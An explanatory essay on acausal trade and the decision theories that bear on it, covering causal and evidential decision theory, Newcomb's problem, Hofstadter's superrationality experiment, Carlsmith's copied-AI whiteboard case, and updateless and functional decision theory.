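# Acausal trade and the decision theories that allow it

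## What acausal trade is and why causal decision theory rejects it

Acausal trade is an exchange of favours between parties who can neither communicate with nor affect each other. It is controversial in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, because one of the field's two standard theories rules it out and the other allows it.

Suppose Ada and Ben live so far apart that no light from one will ever reach the other. Ada wants there to be forests, no matter where, and Ben wants there to be music. Neither cares about what the other wants, but Ada could easily found an orchestra, and Ben owns a bare hillside that he could plant with trees. Whoever does the favour loses some amount c, and the other gains a larger amount b; say c is 1 and b is 10. Each has worked out roughly what the other is like, but neither will ever learn what the other did.

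| | Ben helps | Ben refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada helps** | 9 each | Ada −1, Ben 10 |
| **Ada refuses** | Ada 10, Ben −1 | 0 each |

Both do better if both help than if both refuse. But whatever Ben does, Ada gets 1 more by refusing than by helping, and the same is true for Ben. Game theorists call this a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each player moves only once.

Ada and Ben trade acausally if each helps because they expect the other's choice to depend on their own. *Acausal Trade*, a wiki article on LessWrong, the online forum where the term took hold, describes it more loosely, as two agents each benefiting by predicting what the other wants and doing it. Two strangers who both happened to be generous would fit that description even though they wouldn't be trading.

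The oldest post in LessWrong's index with "acausal trade" in its title dates from July 2011. The wiki article, whose lead author is Joshua Fox, followed in March 2012. That June, *A question about acausal trade* used the phrase as if readers knew it, but also asked for a link to a decent introduction. The underlying problem of how two players who cannot talk could cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is older than the phrase.

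### What sets it apart from ordinary cooperation

Altruism would solve Ada's problem, because if she were fond of Ben, she would value his pleasure in the orchestra and found it whatever he did. In a trade she has no such feeling. She does have to care about trees she will never see. Some people find this odd, but LessWrong contributors point out that people already care about strangers in distant countries and the sufferings of the long dead. Caspar Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, sets up the puzzle with players who care only about their own bank balances.

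Selfish people also cooperate when they expect to meet again, because refusing today may cause the other person to refuse tomorrow. But Ada and Ben each move only once, and neither has a reputation to protect or a court to fear.

Acausal trade is easier to confuse with a deal in which the partner checks up later. Suppose Ben's descendants will one day travel to Ada's region and will plant a forest there if they find an orchestra. Ada will be long dead by then, and she can't be sure these people will exist. But her orchestra would cause them to plant the forest, so she can use ordinary causal reasoning to estimate the odds and decide whether the bet is worth 1. The dependence runs one way, from her act to their response, and she lacks only confirmation that they responded. Everyday examples meant to make acausal trade seem ordinary are often of this kind.

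Without the visit, Ada's reasoning changes. Ben now acts on his guess about her. If he guesses that she will help, he plants the trees even if she then does nothing. She therefore has a reason to help only if his guess somehow depends on what she actually does, although no information about it reaches him. Ben needs the same assurance about her. The dependence has to run in both directions with no causal chain in either, and this two-way dependence is the part that sceptics find hard to accept.

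Stuart Armstrong's *Acausal Trade* calls a trade "fully" acausal only if the partners will never interact in the future. If you play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of yourself in the next room, the two of you will interact afterwards, but you won't if the copy is in another universe. Ada and Ben will never interact either.

### Two rules for choosing

Decision theorists broadly agree that a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. They disagree about which probabilities to use.

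A student might reason that they will either pass an exam or fail it, and that in both cases they would have had more fun not studying, so they shouldn't study. The mistake is to hold the chance of passing fixed when studying would raise it. In Wolfgang Schwarz's version of the case, in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the student has a 90% chance of passing after studying and a 20% chance otherwise. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying has one of −0.6, even though not studying is better whether the student passes or fails. So the probabilities have to vary with the act. The question is whether they should vary with everything the act is evidence for, or only with what it causes.

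Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the first answer: choose the act that would be the best news. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the second: choose the act that causes the best outcome in expectation, and hold fixed everything it cannot cause. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the two rules side by side. With V for the value of the outcome and E for expectation, they come to this:

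EDT: choose the act a that maximises E(V | act = a)

CDT: choose the act a that maximises E(V | do(act = a))

The bar in the EDT rule denotes ordinary conditional probability. You suppose you have learned that you did a, and you update all your beliefs to match, including those about the past and distant places. The "do" in the CDT rule is an operator from Judea Pearl's work on causation. You set the act to a, recompute everything it causally affects, and leave everything else unchanged. The two rules agree in the student's case, where studying is evidence of a pass only because it helps cause one.

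CDT is the newer of the two theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker proposed it in a 1972 letter to David Lewis as a repair to the older theory, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978. It was a response to a puzzle in which the two theories recommend different choices.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You face a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. You may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already forecast your choice, set up the boxes, and left. If she expected you to one-box, she put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. Otherwise, she left it empty.

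Under EDT, the probability that the box is full changes with what you do. One-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 plus 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. So the evidential decision theorist takes one box.

Under CDT, your choice can't change what is in the box, so the probability p that it is full is the same whichever way you choose. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. Two-boxing therefore dominates one-boxing, meaning that it does better whether the box is full or empty.

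Two-boxers have a better argument than simply pointing to the extra thousand. Imagine a friend who has seen inside the opaque box. *Can you control the past?*, by Joe Carlsmith, credits this idea to the philosopher Gary Drescher. In Schwarz's version, the friend has agreed to signal which choice would leave you better off. She will signal "take both" whether the box is empty or holds the million, because taking both gets you an extra thousand either way. She knows more than you do and is on your side, so surely you should follow her advice. Since you already know what it would be, you can follow it even if no such friend exists.

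This objection is stronger than it may seem. People use expected values because they usually don't know which option is best given all the facts, but here you do know. The evidential decision theorist leaves $1,000 behind knowing that any better-informed adviser would have said to take it. Schwarz adds an exercise for the reader in which EDT recommends paying a large sum to avoid learning a plain fact, which looks like a problem for the theory. Suppose the predictor threatens to show you what is in the box unless you pay £100,000. EDT tells you to pay, because once you had seen the contents you would take both boxes, whatever they were, and taking both is strong evidence that the box is empty. With Schwarz's 95% predictor (and prizes in pounds), refusing to pay is worth about £51,000, and paying and then one-boxing is worth £850,000.

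A one-boxer could respond by rejecting the principle behind the friend example, which is that if you would prefer A to B on learning any possible answer to some question, you should prefer A to B now. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, has a counterexample, which Schwarz discusses in *Preference Reflection*. Before a battle, you can spend your money on armour or on drink. A time traveller offers to reveal whether you will survive. If you will die, the armour was a waste of money, and if you will live, you didn't need it. So you should prefer the drink on either answer, yet obviously you should buy the armour. Schwarz isn't persuaded, because if you have decided against armour and learn that you will die, you should suspect that armour would have stopped the fatal blow, which gives you little reason to be content with the drink. But Schwarz also expects intuitions about the battle to divide the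 same way they divide about the boxes, in which case the example won't change anyone's mind.

One-boxers also reply that people who take one box end up rich. Causal decision theorists answer that people who fly business class are rich too, but flying business class didn't make them rich. In their view, the one-boxer had a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and took the smaller sum. The dispute remains unresolved. Jack Spencer and Ian Wells (2017), in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, give up causal dominance as a general principle but defend two-boxing on other grounds. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Carlsmith cites, 31% would take both boxes, 21% would take one, and 47% gave some other answer.

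### The condition for trade

Ada faces Newcomb's problem. David Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the two puzzles are the same, with the other prisoner's choice in place of the contents of the opaque box. No one has to predict your choice in advance, as long as your million depends on something that you can't influence but that tends to match your choice. The choice of a replica of you in the same situation would do, and so, less reliably, would another person's.

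That makes it possible to say exactly when helping pays. If Ada helps, she can expect b times the probability that Ben helps given that she does, minus her cost c. If she refuses, she can expect b times the probability that Ben helps given that she doesn't. Helping is the better choice when

[P(Ben helps, given that Ada helps) − P(Ben helps, given that Ada refuses)] × b > c

Suppose she puts the first probability at 60% and the second at 45%. The difference is 0.15, and multiplying it by 10 gives 1.5, which is more than the 1 she gives up by helping. Now suppose she thinks Ben is so generous that he will help with 95% probability whatever she does. The difference is then zero, and she has no reason to help. The trade depends on how much Ben's choice varies with hers, not on how generous he is. Any doubt about whether someone like Ben exists also shrinks the difference.

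Lewis gives the same condition as a threshold on the average of Ada's confidence that Ben will match her if she helps and her confidence that he will match her if she refuses. The bracket equals twice that average minus one, so helping is worthwhile once the average exceeds (1 + c/b)/2. That threshold is 55% for Ada, and 50.05% when c is a thousand dollars and b is a million. A faint resemblance between the partners would therefore be enough, provided that resemblance counts as a reason to help.

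For a causal decision theorist it doesn't, because applying "do" to Ada's act leaves Ben's probability of helping unchanged. The bracket becomes p − p, so the expected benefit is zero however large b is, and Ada loses c by helping. No further evidence about Ben could change this, because the zero comes from the rule and not from any estimate of what he is like. Lewis accepted that it is rational to defect however alike the two partners are, even if they are certain to choose alike. The imaginary friend, who can see Ben's hillside, would also tell Ada to refuse.

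The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a position open to causal decision theorists in Newcomb's problem: it is rational to cultivate a habit of one-boxing beforehand, because the habit will prompt the predictor to fill the box, even though one-boxing itself is irrational. This doesn't help Ada, because it relies on your earlier character affecting the prediction, and nothing Ada has ever been or done has had any effect on Ben.

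A commenter on *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* suggests that even CDT permits trade by way of simulation. The reasoning is presumably that if Ben predicts Ada by running a detailed simulation of her, she can't be sure that she isn't the simulation, and a simulated Ada's choice causes Ben's. But this trade relies on a causal chain, so it doesn't change CDT's verdict on the original case.

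LessWrong's article responds to the worry that one partner might back out at the last moment by saying that the other, if clever enough, would have predicted it. This begs the question against CDT. The causal decision theorist agrees that Ben may be an excellent predictor, but says that his prediction is already fixed, whether or not it is accurate.

So a theory that permits the trade has to put something other than zero in the bracket and justify it. EDT does this by treating Ada's choice as evidence about Ben. But EDT, at least on a simple reading, counts every other kind of evidence too. If a gene caused both a taste for smoking and cancer, and smoking itself did no harm, EDT would seem to imply that smokers should quit, even though quitting couldn't change their genes. Leslie (1991) proposed a narrower link, "quasi-causing", in which one person's act guarantees the same act by an exact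 double. You could quasi-cause a bird's death in your double's half of the universe by throwing a stone at a bird in your own. But this link covers only exact doubles, and Ben isn't Ada's double. Ada still needs a reason to let her choice bear on a choice it doesn't cause, preferably one that wouldn't also have her give up smoking when it does no harm.

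## Cooperation between identical reasoners: Hofstadter and Carlsmith

Ada's case would be easier if Ben thought exactly as she does. In his June 1983 Scientific American column, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that players who reason alike should cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, even if they don't care about each other. He called this reasoning superrationality. *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985) reprints the column with a postscript about a friend he could not persuade.

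Hofstadter sent a letter to twenty friends, asking each for a single move, C (cooperate) or D (defect), which would be played against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators would earn $3 each, two defectors would earn $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator would earn $5 while the cooperator got nothing. If everyone cooperated, each would get $57, and if everyone defected, each would get $19. He asked them to make as much money as they could for themselves and not to consult anyone.

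His argument for C goes like this:

1. Every player knows that all twenty are in the same position.
2. Every player decides by reasoning alone, and knows that the others do too.
3. Reason gives everyone the same answer to the same question.
4. So either all twenty cooperate or all twenty defect.
5. $57 is better than $19, so a rational player cooperates.

Hofstadter defends the claim about reason with an example from arithmetic. Two schoolchildren in different counties will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13, even if they never communicate. If you had other people's answers in sealed envelopes and corrected your own from 49 to 39, you would then expect to find 39 in the envelopes, even though your correction didn't change their contents. In the same way, a player who switches from D to C should revise their guess about what the others wrote, even if the others wrote it last week.

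This kind of cooperation requires each player to be rational and to count on the others being rational, on their counting on it in turn, and so on. Hofstadter calls players who meet this condition superrational. According to LessWrong, he never published a full theory of the idea and worked from examples instead.

He did check whether the players might do better by leaving the choice to chance. Take two players who each cooperate with probability p. Both cooperate with probability p², which pays you $3. You defect alone with probability p(1 − p), which pays $5, and you both defect with probability (1 − p)², which pays $1. The total is 1 + 3p − p², which climbs from $1 at p = 0 to $3 at p = 1, so the dice add nothing. (This depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector got more than $6, players bound to use the same p would do better to defect some of the time.)

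In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, the Platonia dilemma, the players need dice. An eccentric trillionaire offers a billion dollars to one of twenty leading rational thinkers, on condition that exactly one of them replies. If all of them reply, or none do, nobody wins. Hofstadter proposes that each reply with probability 1/20. Exactly one person then replies about 38% of the time, so each player has just under a 2% chance of winning. Someone whose roll comes up wrong will want to reply anyway, having nothing to lose. Hofstadter answers that a person who would do that had never really decided to abide by the die.

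### Whether reason gives a single answer

Fourteen of the twenty friends defected and got $43 each. The six who cooperated got $15.

Worse for Hofstadter, none of the cooperators he quotes had followed his argument. Chris Morgan flipped a coin. The philosopher Dan Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it, and Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. Among the defectors, Sidney Nagel had lost sleep trying and failing to find a justification for cooperating, because nothing he did would affect anyone else's choice. Martin Gardner defected with a sigh after getting lost in a regress of guesses about other people's guesses.

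Hofstadter could say that the fourteen defectors made a mistake in their reasoning, as people sometimes do. But the argument needs the players to be able to rely on each other's reasoning, and here they plainly couldn't. Each cooperator would have made $39 by defecting if the other moves had stayed the same. Hofstadter would object to holding the other moves fixed when everyone reasons alike, but nobody else's move depended on Morgan's coin flip.

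The dilemma also differs from the division. If 49 is the wrong answer to the division, it stays wrong however many people write it down, but Hofstadter says his solution to the dilemma is self-reinforcing, because the more convinced you are of your move, the more certain you should be that the others will make it too. He says this holds for D as well as for C, so you can't work out which answer everyone will reach just from knowing that they will all reach the same one. Lewis, who would defect even against a partner certain to choose as he does, could accept everything in Hofstadter's list down to the fourth line. He rejects the step to the fifth, where a player chooses as if their own move determined everyone's. The dispute between the evidential and causal theories here is entirely about that step, which doesn't follow from the claim that reason has only one answer.

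The friend in the postscript, a logician named Bob Wolf, called the situation a paradox with no rational solution and said he would therefore defect. Hofstadter was indignant at the "therefore". But Wolf's position is better than it sounds, because if reason doesn't determine what people do, one player's move is little evidence of another's, and the argument for C fails.

Wolf also invented a game that worried Hofstadter more. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000. If anyone does, those who pushed get $100 and the rest get nothing. Refraining seems the obvious choice until you suspect that one of the twenty might waver. That makes you waver slightly, and you realise that everyone else is probably wavering too, which is a much stronger reason to push. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt" and suspects that sharp logicians would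 succumb to it sooner than a group of amiable people who think more slowly.

A small doubt need not make pushing the better choice. If you give each of the others a 1% chance of pushing, there is an 83% chance that all nineteen refrain, so refraining has an expected value of about $826. The sure $100 would be better only if you thought each of them had more than about an 11% chance of pushing. But superrational players can't keep the doubt at 1%, because each one's confidence depends on everyone else's.

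### How alike the players must be

Later writers mostly dropped the claim about universal reason and asked how closely two particular players match. The standard case is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which you play against someone who reasons exactly as you do. Yudkowsky and Soares give it these payoffs, with yours listed first:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | $1,000,000, $1,000,000 | $0, $1,001,000 |
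| **You defect** | $1,001,000, $0 | $1,000, $1,000 |

The amounts come from Lewis, who used them to show that the game is two Newcomb problems, one for each player. By his threshold, EDT recommends cooperating when the chance that the players' choices match is above 50.05%.

Hofstadter's payoffs require a closer match. Let q be the probability that your twin chooses as you do, whichever way you choose. Cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth q + 5(1 − q), so cooperating is better only if q exceeds 5/7, or about 71%.

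The gap between those two thresholds matters for Hofstadter's friends. One of them, Scott Buresh, noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, correctly predicted six or seven cooperators, and then defected. Hofstadter complains that Buresh used his own mind as a sample of the others but left out his final decision.

Suppose you count your own choice as evidence, and begin by treating every share of cooperators, from none to all, as equally likely. By Laplace's rule of succession, if you cooperate, your estimate of the chance that the next person cooperates rises to 2/3, and if you defect, it falls to 1/3. So q is 2/3, which is far more than Lewis's stakes require but less than the 5/7 needed in Hofstadter's game. A cooperator can expect $2 from each encounter and a defector $2.33, so even an evidential decision theorist would have sent Hofstadter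 a D.

### Writing on a distant whiteboard

In *Can you control the past?* (2021), Carlsmith uses a case in which q is as high as it can be. You are a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities make a perfect copy of you, put it far away, and give you both the same inputs, including a whiteboard and some markers. Each of you can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000. You will both make the same choice whether or not reason has one answer, because if your reasoning is muddled, your copy's is muddled in the same way.

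If you want some words to appear on your copy's whiteboard, you only have to write them on your own. You couldn't make the two boards differ even if someone offered you ten million dollars to do it. Carlsmith concludes that in every practical sense you control what the copy does, although no signal could reach it in time, and he calls this acausal control. Either you both pay or neither of you does, so you are choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000, and he finds it "totally crazy" to take the thousand.

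The control extends to the past. Suppose the copying happened on Monday and you choose on Friday. Your state on Monday, together with the program that has run since, already fixed what you would do. If you cooperate on Friday, it will always have been true that Monday's state leads to cooperation. An untouched backup from Monday, run with the same inputs, would also cooperate. You haven't changed the past in the sense of replacing one event with another. But you can't change a determined future in that sense either, and people still think they decide what happens in it.

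Carlsmith's reasoning relies on compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even though earlier events determine it. Opponents of free will argue that you are not free because the past and the laws of nature allow only one choice, and you control neither. Carlsmith reverses the argument, reasoning that because you are free to choose and only one choice fits the past and the laws, you must in some sense control them. Someone who rejects compatibilism can reject this argument, but would then have to explain how the copies choose anything. A causal decision theorist can accept compatibilism but say that if you had chosen differently, the past would have been the same and a law of nature would have failed. So compatibilism allows for acausal control but doesn't prove that such control should guide your choice.

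Carlsmith's more direct objection is that CDT uses expected values that you shouldn't expect. Suppose you begin 99% sure that your copy will defect. CDT holds that probability fixed and values cooperating at $10,000 and defecting at $11,000. But you know that if you cooperate, your copy will too, and you will get $1,000,000. A causal decision theorist can reply that the $10,000 is only for ranking acts by what they cause, not for forecasting what you will get. That reply is consistent, but it gives up the usual reason for caring about expected value, which is that it measures how well you can expect to do.

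Advice from the friend who could see into Newcomb's opaque box is also less persuasive here. She would tell you to take the $1,000 whatever your copy was doing. But if only you get her advice, you and your copy no longer have the same inputs. If you both get it and follow it, you each end up with $1,000.

Three decades earlier, Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, had attacked the dominance argument by replacing the replica with an actor who watches you and copies your choice, with occasional mistakes. Defecting still looks better whichever choice the actor makes, yet it would be foolish, because your choice causes the actor's. So dominance is a safe guide only when the other choice doesn't depend on yours. Lewis would agree, but would say that only causal dependence counts. Leslie challenges him to explain why, when the replica's choice matches yours as reliably as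 the actor's does.

Carlsmith doesn't think the copy has to be perfect. You might have a blue hat and your copy a red one, or the copying might have introduced small errors. Your whiteboards might then differ, but the two of you might still choose the same button. A light that tells you your copy has already chosen is more of a problem, because your copy never saw the light, and some people who see it decide they may as well defect.

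Nate Soares, who co-wrote *Functional Decision Theory*, objects to Carlsmith's framing. Carlsmith finds it strange that "you" can move a distant hand because he takes "you" to mean one of the two bodies. Soares holds that if the same mind is running in two places, you are in both, so it is not surprising that both hands move. He also distinguishes a person from the much smaller procedure that the person uses to decide. Two people would need identical minds to make matching drawings on two whiteboards, but they need only the same decision procedure to make matching moves in a simple game. Two strangers who do the same short calculation will make the same move, and Soares would say that the calculation controls them both and that neither stranger controls the other.

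Carlsmith replied that this was a coherent way to talk, but he expected the case to keep feeling like magic. If his decision procedure were also running in a squid-like creature ten light years away, he would still seem to himself to be controlling something other than himself. Much of this is a disagreement about the word "you". For acausal trade, though, Soares's version requires less, since Ben would only have to decide as Ada does on this one question, not be her double.

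### Two attempts to save causal decision theory

A causal decision theorist might try to get the million without accepting any of this. As in Ada's case, you may be a simulation, and then your choice in Newcomb's problem would cause the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calculates the result for even odds that you are a simulation. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if you are and loses $1,000 if you aren't, so a causal decision theorist would expect it to come out $499,500 ahead on average.

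This works only if the simulation cares about the real person's money. Carlsmith imagines a selfish simulation that the predictor will switch off as soon as it has chosen. The simulation gains nothing either way, so the only case that matters to you is the one in which you are real, and in that case CDT takes both boxes. The twin prisoner's dilemma assumes that both twins are selfish, and whichever twin you are, cooperating costs you $1,000 and sends the million to the other. If you can see that your hat is the blue one, you also know which twin you are.

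Cooper and colleagues apply the idea to complicated cases in which the simulations do share the agent's goals. In one case, Dorothea plays against her twin Theodora. Theodora decides twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Each time, she behaves as if she sampled three of Dorothea's choices and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Dorothea can therefore treat herself as either the real Dorothea or one of six simulations.

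CDT then allows her to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, which is the best plan she could have made in advance. But it also allows her to defect every time, or to cooperate with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst plan of all. Each is stable, meaning that if she expects to follow it, she has no causal reason to depart from it. Cooper and colleagues also prove that when a partner's behaviour can jump in response to small changes in the agent's, in some cases no reasonable belief about who one is makes CDT agree with the best plan.

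The other idea is to commit in advance. If you learn on Sunday that the authorities will copy you on Monday, then under CDT you should commit to cooperating, because the copy will inherit the commitment. If you learn only on Tuesday, it is too late for your commitment to affect the copy. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, agree that an outside programmer who could edit just one of the two after the copying should make it defect, since the two would then no longer match. But if you edit yourself on Tuesday to defect, your copy makes the same edit, and you both get $1,000.

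Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT generally tells an agent to abandon CDT for future problems of this kind but keep it for those already under way. Arbital's *Son of CDT* is named after the agent that a CDT agent would build to replace itself. This replacement cooperates with copies made after it was switched on and defects against copies made before, however alike they are. Some causal decision theorists accept this and say it can be rational to choose differently depending on the date. Because Ada has never had any effect on Ben, no date would be early enough for this approach to make her cooperate with him. Carlsmith is tempted to ignore dates and follow whatever policy he would once have wanted to commit to, but he doubts that anyone can say how far back "once" should go.

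## Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory

Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory all build on Soares's idea that a single calculation can control two strangers. In each theory, an agent treats its choice as the output of a computation that may be running in several places at once, such as its own head, its twin's head, and a predictor's model of it. If the output were different, it would be different in all of those places. So if Ben's choice comes from the same computation as Ada's, her bracket is no longer zero. The theories' inventors also wanted to avoid EDT's apparent advice that smokers should quit because of a gene.

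Eliezer Yudkowsky published timeless decision theory (TDT) in 2010. To apply it, you draw a causal graph, with arrows from each thing to whatever it affects, and add a node for the result of the abstract computation you are carrying out. Arrows run from that node to your act and to anything else that depends on the same result, such as your twin's move. CDT applies the "do" operator to your act, while TDT applies it to that node, so your twin's move changes along with yours.

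A TDT agent still updates on what it sees in the ordinary way. According to *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the funder Open Philanthropy, this updating is TDT's mistake, because it makes the agent refuse to pay in a problem called counterfactual mugging.

### Dai's updateless theory

In 2009 Yudkowsky had not yet published TDT and seemed unlikely to do so soon, so Wei Dai, another LessWrong contributor, put together an alternative in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. It became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai asks you to imagine that you are a decision algorithm:

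1. You have your own source code, S, and a string, X, that holds all your memories and sensory data. You must return an output, Y.
2. The world is a program that calls S as a subroutine, perhaps in several places. Wherever it calls S with input X, it gets Y.
3. Other parts of the world may run different code that is logically tied to S, for instance because it always gives the same answer. Your choice of Y affects those parts too.
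4. You may not know which program the world is, so you consider a list of candidates, with a probability for each and a utility for each way it might run.
5. For each possible Y, you estimate how the programs would run if S returned Y on input X. You return the Y with the highest expected utility.

The last step relies on what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that gives probabilities to logical facts you can't work out for certain. Dai leaves open how it would do this. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as a formula:

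EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

Here E is one way all the programs might run, U(E) is its utility, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that they would run that way if S returned Y on input X. The sum covers every E.

Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, she asks you for $100. On tails, she gives you $10,000, but only if she predicted that you would have paid on heads. You start with $100, the coin has landed heads, and she is asking for the money. If she predicts perfectly, you end up with these amounts:

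| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay on heads** | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| **Refuse on heads** | $100 | $100 | $100 |

After seeing heads, causal and evidential decision theorists both ignore the tails outcomes and refuse to pay, since keeping $100 is better than having nothing. UDT still considers both outcomes, and its output on heads also affects what happens on tails, through the prediction. It therefore compares an expected $5,050 from paying with $100 from refusing, and pays.

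An agent like this can still learn, as Dai's second example shows. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and the algorithm has to give the probability of red before each draw. After two reds, its best answer is 3/8, the same as for an agent that updates. In branches where the draws went differently, S never receives the input "two reds", so its answer to that input has no effect there. UDT differs from ordinary updating only when your choice affects a branch you have already ruled out.

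The 2009 version had a flaw, which Dai corrected in February 2010. Suppose two copies of an agent have the same goals. One sees the number 1 and the other sees the number 2. Each picks A or B, and they win only if their picks differ. On input 1, the algorithm compares returning A with returning B, but which is better depends on what it returns on input 2, which it hasn't yet computed. If it assigns equal probability to A and B on input 2, the two options tie on input 1. A fixed tie-breaking rule could then make both copies pick A and lose.

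The corrected version, UDT 1.1, has the agent choose a whole policy before it looks at its input. The agent compares every function f from inputs to outputs and picks the one with the highest value of Σ M(f, E) × U(E). The policies "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2" tie for the highest value. Both copies break the tie in the same way, so they choose the same policy and pick different letters.

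In another example, from LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, you see the result of a coin toss and choose between $10 and $20, but you get nothing if a simulation of you that saw the other side would have chosen differently. The 2009 algorithm might take $10 because it expects the simulation to take $10. UDT 1.1 corrects this and always takes $20. The correction matters for trade because partners seldom have to do the same favour. Ada, for example, has to found an orchestra, while Ben has to plant trees.

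### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the version that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote for academic philosophers. Their example, which is similar to Hofstadter's schoolchildren, is a pair of working calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both will show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, even if humans built one and aliens independently built the other. You can't coherently imagine the sum coming out differently on only one of them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems that compute the same function both "subjunctively depend" on it.

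If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours match, but there is no subjunctive dependence between them, because one would still be pink if the other's owner had bought a green one instead. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a clerk who copies down the first calculator's answer would have written something else if the answer had been different.

FDT uses subjunctive dependence where CDT uses causal dependence, so its formula applies the "do" to the decision function and not to the act. If x is what the agent has observed, P is her beliefs and G is a graph of what depends on what, the rule is:

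FDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

FDT(P, G, x) stands for the output of the FDT rule on those inputs. The agent sets that output to each option in turn and recomputes everything that depends on it, including other people's predictions of her. She uses her observations to identify which output to set, but not to rule out possibilities. In counterfactual mugging, she sets the output for "I have seen heads", the prediction changes with it, and she pays. The published formula picks one output at a time, as UDT did in 2009, but Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that picks whole policies.

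In Newcomb's problem, FDT gives the same expected values as EDT, and an FDT agent takes one box. The two theories recommend different choices in the smoking lesion problem, a version of the smoking gene case with numbers. A lesion makes people want to smoke and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, which only 1% of other people get. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. A simple evidential decision theorist doesn't smoke, but an FDT agent does. The lesion doesn't compute her decision function or contain a model of it, so when she imagines a different output, her chance of having the lesion stays the same.

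To show that this distinction isn't arbitrary, Yudkowsky had already asked what a causal decision theorist would agree to in advance. Before the predictor made its forecast, she would gladly commit to taking one box, but she would see no point in committing not to smoke.

The smoking case is weak evidence against EDT, though. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call it "badly confused". In a population of evidential decision theorists, nobody would smoke, so smoking and the lesion couldn't be correlated. The agent also has to be unaware of her own desires, because if she noticed a craving, that would already be evidence of the lesion, and smoking would add no more.

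XOR blackmail, which Soares and Fallenstein devised, avoids these problems. You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends you a letter asking for $1,000. The letter says she has sent it only because exactly one of two things is true: you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and won't.

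An evidential decision theorist reasons that, given the letter, paying means there are no termites and refusing means there are, so she pays. But her response to the letter can't affect the termites. If the chance of termites is 1%, someone who would refuse loses $10,000 on average. Someone who would pay loses $10,990, because she has the same chance of termites and also pays $1,000 in the 99% of cases where her house is sound. Knowing her own desires perfectly wouldn't help the evidential decision theorist.

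FDT and CDT both recommend refusing to pay. A CDT agent imagines that paying would change neither whether the letter came nor whether she has termites. An FDT agent agrees about the termites but imagines that paying would change whether the letter came.

### Imagining a different output

If a function returns "cooperate" on some input, it couldn't have returned anything else, just as 6288 + 1048 couldn't have been 3159. FDT nevertheless requires the agent to work out what would follow if it had. This is one of Schwarz's main complaints in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a published referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. In mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. If FDT recommends one box, then supposing that it recommended two would let you derive both that the opaque box is empty and that it is full. Schwarz also asks whether, if you suppose that FDT gave a different answer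 to this problem, you should also suppose that it gave different answers to others.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they have no complete account of such suppositions, and call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They consider having the agent ask "What if I used a different decision function?" instead, which describes a possible situation. But for this to work in Newcomb's problem, the agent must also imagine the predictor forecasting as if the original function had behaved differently, which is again an impossible supposition.

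Proponents of FDT reply that the difficulty of reasoning about logical impossibilities is technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an open conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. The comparison works best while the agent is still deciding. But an FDT agent in Newcomb's problem can be almost sure that she will take one box and still need a sensible answer about what would happen if she took two.

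Their other reply is stronger. A causal decision theorist in a deterministic world can perform only one act, yet she too compares several. Schwarz would say that we still understand imagining a different act much better than imagining different mathematics, and that seems right. But if being unable to choose otherwise were enough to rule out comparing options, it would rule out CDT too.

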